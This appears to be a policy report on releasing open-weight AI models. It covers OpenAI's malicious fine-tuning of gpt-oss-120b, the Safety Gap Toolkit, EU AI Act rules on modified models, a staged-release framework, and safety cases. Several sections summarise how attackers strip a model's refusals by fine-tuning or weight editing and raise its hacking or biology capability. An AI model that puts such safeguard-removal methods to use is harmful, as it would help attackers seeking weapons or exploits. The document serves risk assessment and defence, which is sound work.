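Moonshot's 81.0% applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro as published. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI also tested copies that it had tried to make dangerous. It assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and asked how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity.

Other developers had published no comparable tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three of them had disclosed and found no sign that any had tested a model with its safeguards removed. Meta reported testing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a brief section on refusals, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

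### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat.

OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in hazardous biology. It left self-improvement out of the fine-tuning tests because the model was far from High in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

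*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical person or group that understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. In the notation of the safety claim, M is further training of the finished model, B is a few million dollars and τ is the High threshold.

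An attacker with that budget would be close to not needing OpenAI's weights. At $3 an hour, the chip time used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6 million, so the imagined attacker mainly lacks the data, expertise and earlier experiments that went into the model.

### What the modified copies could do

OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning. In one part, it used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. In the other part, OpenAI tried to raise capability by training one copy further on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises with access to a terminal. It used the same training system as for its own reasoning models.

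OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged to be below High in both areas. For biology, it also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how gpt-oss compared.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Below | No clear difference | Above |
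| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile, below the consensus answer |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below | Clearly above all three | Below |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and probed the model by hand. OpenAI reports that the modified model was less reliable than o3 across the whole assessment and gave answers with less depth.

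Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, so the modified copy probably knew little more biology than the original. Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. On the questions that required long written answers, the published model scored 0 because it refused them all, while the modified copy beat the experts' score of about 20%.

The original model attempted every cybersecurity task, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. Extra training raised the model's score on professional-level hacking contests by less than the margin of error, leaving it three points below o3 in the model card's figures. No model completed an attack unaided on any of five simulated networks. OpenAI also tried three other ways to improve the results, including fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions, and none added more than four points.

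OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after this training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* states that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### The outside review

OpenAI showed an early draft of the research to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and published its own account of the review (METR, 2025). OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists 8.

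Some of the changes made the tests more convincing. OpenAI added training data for finding errors in lab procedures, the model's weakest area. It also corrected a test that had overestimated performance and reran every model on the new version.

However, METR's review covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

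METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes the decision holistically. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

Outsiders can therefore check that the modified gpt-oss was mostly below o3, but not how far o3 was below High. In biology, that gap may have been small. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, and by the time gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged even its most capable released models to be well below High.

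### Whether modified copies will stay below High

The argument for release has two premises:

1. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b stayed below High.
2. The release added little to what people could already do with open models.

OpenAI can't withdraw the weights, so the claim about the High capability threshold has to hold for as long as people keep copies, which is much longer than the tests could cover.

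In a footnote, METR describes a case that it says OpenAI's threat model excluded. A biology company with more money than the imagined attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the result, and a novice could then start from the company's model at almost no cost. A budget for each attacker therefore doesn't limit the total training that a derivative has received, because people can build on one another's work.

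Training methods also improve. In 2025 OpenAI's training system was probably better than anything most attackers had, so its failure to reach High is fairly reassuring for that year, but less so for later attackers who use the methods of 2027 or 2028. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* lists ways its tests may have fallen short. The training sets were small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, and an attacker could train the model on the kind of biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

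Better tools around the model may matter even more, at least for hacking. OpenAI gave the model only a basic browser and terminal. Many of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Better software might correct some of these without changing the model's weights. The paper cites earlier work that improved results by using software to divide a task among several agents.

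Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level contest problems if it had 367 attempts at each. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but the same number against a live system would probably attract attention.

The released model therefore needed to be far enough below the threshold that all these later improvements would not push it over. Because the threshold is secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was.

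### Whether the release added little

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. OpenAI emphasized this risk more for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

The biology comparison presumably overstated any lead gpt-oss had, because OpenAI didn't maliciously fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, which would have raised their scores. This makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. But benchmark scores may not reflect differences such as how easy the models are to fine-tune. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so it may be cheaper to misuse than a larger model with the same scores.

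In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the modified model only with o3, which is closed, so its results can't show that gpt-oss added little to what open models could do. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, later published scores for unmodified models on two hacking benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 36.0. On Cybench, they scored 49.5 and 35.5. The release may therefore have advanced open models' hacking ability somewhat, although CAISI's table doesn't include the versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 available in August 2025, one of which may already have matched gpt-oss. OpenAI's cybersecurity case depends mainly on the claim that the model was below the High threshold.

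The marginal biological risk of gpt-oss fell while OpenAI was still assessing it, without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the modified copy generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would no longer significantly raise the level of open models in biology.

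### A series of small steps

Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a scale of dangerous capability, High begins at 100, and developers consider an advance of up to 3 points acceptable. Seven successive releases could each add 3 points and bring open models to 101, and every one would pass a test of marginal risk. In general, n releases that each add at most ε can raise the level by up to n·ε.

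An absolute limit at 100 would block the seventh release. This is why *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* recommends also considering absolute risk, and warns that a series of open releases could reach High without any clear jump. But an absolute limit protects the public only if every developer follows one. If a single developer publishes a model that scores 101, a marginal test permits the others to do the same.

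The usual reply is that holding back one model achieves nothing when people can download another that is just as dangerous. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used this argument for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models released in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* observes that people can already download comparable or stronger models and that defenders already have to deal with them. Withholding Inkling would have deprived researchers and businesses of a model they could adapt, with little gain in safety.

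OpenAI describes a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capability as "important but not sufficient", because the model might still make existing capabilities easier to use. It also expects the balance of risks to change as its own models approach the frontier.

I find no good answer to this reply for a single developer whose model is clearly behind the best open ones.

It works less well as a rule for every developer, because each release joins the baseline for the next, even if no one tested it with its safeguards removed.

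The baseline has also moved in large jumps. In 2026, British and American government testers ran open-weight models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, GLM-5.2, which the testers considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, reached step 11 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. Forkast reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A marginal test against GLM-5.2 should have flagged an advance of that size.

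One premise behind the gpt-oss release was that modified copies would remain below High, which becomes harder to be sure of as methods and tools improve. The other premise becomes stronger as open models improve, because attackers have less need for gpt-oss when better models are available. In CAISI's tests, for example, the later Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, 8 points more than gpt-oss.

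### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's tests, which required a leading training system and specialist data. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, offer a simpler measurement that compares a model before and after someone removes its safeguards. They estimate its effective dangerous capability as

E(w) = A(w) · C(w),

where A is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and C is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. The safety gap for a modification m is E(m(w)) − E(w).

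Suppose a model answers 85% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective capability is about 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% without changing its knowledge, its effective capability rises to about 0.81, a gap of 0.77. For a model with 55% accuracy and the same change in compliance, the gap is only about 0.5.

These numbers are close to the real ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while modified copies complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy. The gap between the original and modified models grew with size in both families.

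Before modification, effective capability was roughly the same at every size, because the larger models contained more knowledge but still refused. A tester who measured only the original models would have seen little difference in danger between the smallest Llama and one 405 times as large.

The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning and by directly editing the weights without training. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit made little difference to quality, but the researchers could not apply it to the 405-billion-parameter model because of software and hardware limits.

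Multiplying the two scores gives only a rough estimate. Most WMDP questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that answers them well may do worse on a dangerous request, in which case the formula overstates the danger. Guessing also inflates accuracy. A model that knew nothing and complied with every request would still get an effective capability of about 0.25. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so the smallest Llama's 55% may reflect very little knowledge. Effective capability could therefore rise more steeply with model size than the formula suggests.

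The toolkit also measures less than OpenAI did, because it estimates what a model can do once its refusals are gone, without trying to teach it anything dangerous or giving it better tools. A developer could use it as a low-effort first check, but a small gap would not rule out a large increase in capability from further training.

### Tests published since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of several prominent image and video generators, which people commonly use to make deepfakes, in the review that found tampering tests only for gpt-oss. They found no tampering tests for these generators.

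Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests for Inkling. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a release date of July 15, 2026. The company fine-tuned copies of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. It reports that the copies gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI separately tested Inkling in the same areas before release and found nothing that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open models.

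Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test, but its own version seems less demanding. It describes training the models to comply, but mentions no further training to raise their dangerous capabilities. It also gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison with other open models was. The result is informative about an attacker who only wants to remove the refusals, but much less informative about the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined.

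The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point has called for developers to test, before an open release, how well a model's safeguards resist removal. Such a test could reveal a safeguard that is unusually easy to remove. But researchers have defeated the built-in safeguards of every popular open-weight model they tried, so a developer learns more by assuming removal will succeed and measuring what the modified model can do.

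## Rules for releasing and modifying open-weight models

A developer that tests modified copies of its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has to decide which modifications to cover and how much risk to accept. Two sets of rules are now relevant to those decisions. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, assigns responsibility for a modified model mainly by the amount of computation. Under the voluntary framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI, developers should judge the risk from modified copies before any release.

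### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission decides which models and companies the duties cover. The Commission mainly uses training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions or multiplications).

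| Training compute | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The model counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. |
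| A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's compute | Whoever made the modification becomes the provider of the modified model. |

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license can skip much of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission won't exempt a model from the systemic-risk category because of existing or planned mitigations. This rule suits open-weight models because users can remove the mitigations.

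The Commission treats a provider's own later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, which starts with the main training run. A provider of a systemic-risk model must therefore keep assessing it through every round of retraining.

The Commission regards a person or company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate that compute instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

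A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including evaluation.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. According to Tse and colleagues, the Code requires model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for openly licensed models with systemic risk. The European Commission expects to ask providers that don't follow the Code for more detail, including details of modifications made during a model's life.

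### How far fine-tuning falls below the criterion

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The one-third criterion is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A common estimate of training compute is 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per weight to calculate its output (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate the gradients. Fine-tuning this model on one million tokens therefore takes

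6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

which is over five million times less than the criterion. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would do that much computation in about 25 minutes.

N is the same for the original training and the fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and the criterion depends only on the number of training tokens. A modifier becomes a provider when it trains on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The original training in this example used about 17 trillion tokens, so the hospital could fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens of medical notes before becoming a provider.

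The attacks described in earlier sections fall far below this criterion. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack on their filtered models was one of the longest, and it used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, or about 1/600 of the criterion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a case in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training.

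Compute is a poor measure of how much danger a modification adds. The original developer used 10²⁵ FLOP to give the model its knowledge, so an attacker only has to remove its refusals, which can raise compliance with dangerous requests from 5% to 95% with almost no further compute. Conversely, a company that trained the model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless text would become a provider even if the model were no more dangerous than before.

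Compute can also be a misleading measure when a modification teaches the model something dangerous. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* quotes Z.AI's statement that its model GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Those gains included unexpectedly fast improvement at finding and exploiting software flaws. If another company had done the same post-training, only the amount of compute it used would have mattered under the one-third criterion, whatever the model had learned.

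### Why the Commission uses compute anyway

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but a modifier can easily estimate compute from the size of the dataset before training starts, without hiring specialists to test for dangerous capabilities. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Setting the limit relative to the original model's compute also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute.

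A much lower threshold would mostly burden people who do no harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Many are derivatives, and Toh and Jain note that a substantial share of the models on public sites come from relatively few original releases. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, a tiny part of the total. If any fine-tuning made someone a provider, the hospital would have to write documentation for its note-taking model, while a person who anonymously uploads a model with its refusals removed would probably ignore the rule.

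So there are good reasons not to make the hospital a provider, but someone still has to assess the risk from small modifications. The Commission says that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third line will change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should include them in its own assessment.

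On that reading, the safety claim would cover every downstream modification up to a budget B of a third of the original training compute. This would be a demanding standard, and the Commission doesn't put it this way. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original chip time would cost about $2 million at $3 per chip-hour, roughly what OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend.

However, only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess such risks, and gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the compute threshold for that category. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, so the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reported come to at most 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁴ at a realistic 40% of peak speed. The total could be higher if OpenAI also generated a lot of private training data, because the compute used to generate it counts toward the threshold. Still, EU law may not have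 required the best-documented test of modified copies so far.

The Commission can place a smaller model in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But that standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that would have qualified a year earlier could stay outside the category. The compute threshold may change as well. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, which tens of models were about to pass, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would save work for developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but more open-weight models could then be released with no legal requirement to test them for systemic risk.

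The law may be more flexible than the one-third figure implies. The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, and removing the refusals from a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens arguably does. The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion almost as a fixed rule and assures developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

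### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

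Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission will still try informal technical discussions first. A regulation on how the Commission conducts model evaluations and fine proceedings took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

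The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups urged EU leaders to go beyond such requests where necessary. The groups want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

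A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission's requests before a release are likely to matter more for open-weight models than its powers afterward.

### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues designed their framework around this problem. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and it adapts an earlier framework for frontier models in general. The earlier framework defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings). The new one adds a safety margin based on four dimensions.

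Three of the four dimensions are sources of risk. Deployment environment means where and how people run the model, including what oversight they have. Threat source means whoever or whatever could cause harm, such as a malicious user, a careless operator or the model's own misbehavior. Enabling capability means what the model can do without further safeguards. The fourth dimension, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

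An open model is deployed in a less controlled environment and has more threat sources than an equally capable closed one. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure an open model's capability after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it, and to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower tested capability than a closed one.

The framework recommends an overall judgment and gives no formula for combining the dimensions. This makes it flexible, but two developers could reach different verdicts on the same model. Societal resilience is especially hard to apply because it varies between countries, while published weights are available in all of them. A model that would do little harm in a country with strong cyber defenses might do serious damage in one without them, so it isn't clear whose resilience the developer should consider.

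### Three zones and the claim about modified copies

After weighing the four dimensions, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, for both the original model and potential modified versions | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with added measures by the developer and hosting sites | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, approved downloads, or access through a hosted service |
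| Red | Unacceptable | No release until a new evaluation supports one |

The green zone explicitly includes uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the safety claim's notation, the developer has to show that H(m(w)) stays below τ for these versions as well as for the original weights w, so a good score on a refusal test is not enough for full release.

The framework doesn't specify a budget for these modifications. Its most capable attacker has resources comparable to a developer's own, and a budget that large would make the claim pointless, so developers will have to choose a lower limit. They should publish it so that readers know what "green" means.

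A green rating for a frontier model also has to depend on something that survives fine-tuning, so it can't depend on trained refusals. The model might lack the dangerous knowledge, for example, or society might be able to cope with what modified versions can do.

Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed models. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but like any test of marginal risk, it can miss the danger of a model that trails the frontier. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail by 3 to 12 months, and when the frontier moves fast, a model a year behind may still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether releases that were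 each acceptable have together added too much risk.

### When to test again

The framework requires retesting after certain kinds of change, such as a material change in training methods, tools or form of release, regardless of how much computation the change used. The post-training that produced GLM-5.3 would therefore require new tests even if it used little computation. So would changes that leave the weights unaltered, such as giving a model a web browser or publishing the weights of a model that was previously available only as a service.

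Both sets of rules call for developers to keep testing their own models, but they differ on modifications made by others. EU law doesn't cover the hospital unless it uses an enormous amount of computation. Tse and colleagues say that companies that adapt, host or deploy models need their own governance processes, but their framework is voluntary. They also don't define "material", so the hospital would have to decide for itself whether fine-tuning on a few thousand medical notes is a material change. It should probably assume that it is, because benign fine-tuning can easily weaken refusals.

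### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. The hacking ability was therefore at least partly the result of deliberate training, although Z.AI called it "emergent" and it may have grown faster than the company expected.

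Tse and colleagues, some of whom are Z.AI staff, use this release as their example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its online service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The model is now available on Hugging Face.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights.

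The delay gave maintainers who learned about a flaw a chance to fix it before attackers could download the model. But two weeks is short for an average of nine vulnerabilities per project, and a fix protects only the users who install it, so a longer delay would have helped more users.

The delay did less to reduce the risk from the weights themselves. Z.AI added safeguards that reject malicious requests and reserved the most sensitive features for vetted partners, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove any restriction inside them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent registration requirements for their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

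The framework requires a staged release that ends with public weights to end in the green zone, so Z.AI would need evidence that even modified versions of GLM-5.3 pose an acceptable risk. The framework's account of the release mentions evaluations by security partners but no fine-tuning tests. Good results from those evaluations would support the decision to give the partners access, but they would provide little evidence about the risk from a copy that someone had trained further for hacking.

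### What open weights make possible

Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of safety training comes from studying open-weight models. Outsiders could retest TAR and compare Llama models before and after fine-tuning because TAR's developers and Meta had published their models. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on a model's internals needs direct access to its weights, and that attack tests are more realistic when testers can use the same tools as attackers. If all weights were private, the public would depend much more on developers' accounts of how their safeguards respond to modification.

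Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or power company can run a model on its own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without sending sensitive data to another company or waiting for its approval. Defenders that can't get access to the best closed models would be worse off without open ones. This matters more as models get better at security work. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Attackers can use the same ability, so the net effect depends on whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

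The argument about access is strongest for countries that cannot train large models themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%. An organization elsewhere can download a small open model, adapt it to a local language and run it on ordinary servers. To use a closed model, it would have to send its data abroad and depend on a foreign company to keep the service available.

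The paper also argues that restrictions can push people toward less visible channels. It cites chip smuggling after American export controls, including one network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on AI, but neither involved a ban on open weights. Some users might switch to monitored services, especially if those were cheap. The paper accepts this and criticizes restrictions that come without such an alternative.

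Its other main argument is that fine-tuning services for closed models share the weakness. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect and stop this misuse, which is convincing if the provider monitors its service. If it doesn't, the two kinds of access differ much less in practice than participants in the debate usually assume.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes regulating the hardware instead. Chips could, for example, record training runs or limit the computation available to anyone who doesn't verify what they are running. This might work against large training runs, but it would face the same difficulty as the EU's one-third criterion. A limit low enough to stop 25 minutes of fine-tuning would also stop much ordinary computing. Older chips without these controls would also remain in use for years.

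Some of the benefits of open release don't require public weights. Vetted researchers can examine a model under a structured access agreement, which would preserve much of the outside scrutiny, though the developer would choose its own critics unless a regulator did. Local control is harder to preserve. A hospital that wants to keep its notes on its own machines, or a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign provider, needs a copy that no outsider can switch off, so the developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

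Even supporters of restriction want to keep most models open. Toh and Jain propose open weights for systems meant for learning, a mix of open and controlled access for research and development, and no public downloads of frontier models. If testers showed that a system's safeguards could be removed, they would also give it the narrowest access in its tier or move it up a tier. Applied literally, this would penalize every popular open-weight model, including many that could do little harm without their safeguards. A more useful rule would base access on what a model can do once its safeguards are removed.

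## Safety cases for models that will be changed

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to combine the test results, data filters and comparisons with other models into one argument that the release is acceptable. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and railways write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics said fixed rules did not encourage developers to examine their systems thoroughly.

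### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The developer first describes the whole system, including any filters and human reviewers, and the setting where it will operate. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into parts and estimates the risk from each part alone and from parts acting together. The case covers a limited period, called the deployment window, and succeeds if the estimated chance of catastrophe in that period is below a limit such as 0.1%.

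Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use. The table's last column adds what each argument requires if people can modify the weights.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Requirement if people can modify the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause the harm in any realistic setting | Modified copies can't cause it either |
| Control | The system can't cause the harm because of the restrictions around it | The restrictions also apply to modified copies |
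| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well | Good behavior survives modification |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The adviser's judgment covers modified copies |

An open release rules out most control arguments, because anyone can run the weights without the developer's restrictions. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusal, which is a form of trustworthiness. This leaves inability as the main safety argument for a model that could otherwise do serious harm.

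Later work at the UK AI Security Institute described safety cases in more detail. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) explains that a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work for hacking. Nobody can directly test the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, so the template breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test.

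Developers support the claims in a safety case mainly in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by listing the ways a model could help attackers and arguing that the risk from each is acceptable. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, the developer might show that a model fails a set of hacking exercises, rather than that it can't find flaws in a power company's software.

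The two steps assume that the list of risks is complete and that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions down as side-claims. They also record defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly.

### A release case with a broken step

Suppose a developer wants to publish Heron, an imaginary model with 30 billion parameters. To keep the case short, it covers only one harm, which is giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. The developer writes:

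1. Heron refused 1,990 of 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons.
2. Those requests resemble the ones malicious users would make.
3. Heron, as published, will therefore rarely help such users.
4. The model refuses in testing, so its derivatives are safe. *(This step fails.)*
5. Publishing Heron will therefore not give novices significant help.

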